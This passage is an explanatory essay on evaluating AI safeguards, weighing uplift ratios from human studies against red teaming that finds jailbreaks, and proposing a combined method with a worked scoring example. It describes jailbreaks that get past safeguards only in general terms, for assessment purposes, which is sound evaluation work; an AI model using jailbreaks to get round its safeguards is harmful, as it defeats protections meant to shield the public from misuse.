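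The ratio also has weaknesses. It is 5 whether a model raises people's success rate from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, although the second change is far more dangerous. If nobody succeeds without the model but somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But some of the studies they review had only eight or ten people in each group, too few to show that nobody could succeed without the model.

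Vaccaro and colleagues still consider red teaming essential, and there are good reasons to look for flaws in a safeguard before anyone knows how much harm they could cause. A jailbreak shows that the safeguard has failed, and the developer can start repairing it at once, whereas a large study with human participants can take months. The same flaw can also become more dangerous if the developer puts the safeguard on a more capable model. Flaws can also seem harmless when they aren't. CAISI, for example, at first wrongly thought the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were harmless.

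This reply justifies searching for weaknesses, but the baseline still matters when a developer decides which weakness to fix first or how much over-refusal to accept in return for fixing it. Anthropic's severity scale includes capability gain for this reason.

A developer could combine the two methods. Suppose novices attempting a harmless substitute task score an average of 20 points with a search engine, 50 with the unprotected model and 26 with the protected one. The safeguards have removed 24 of the 30 points the model added. If a red teamer then finds a jailbreak, the developer can give it to a new group of novices. An average of 28 would mean the jailbreak restores little of the model's help, while 48 would mean it restores nearly all.
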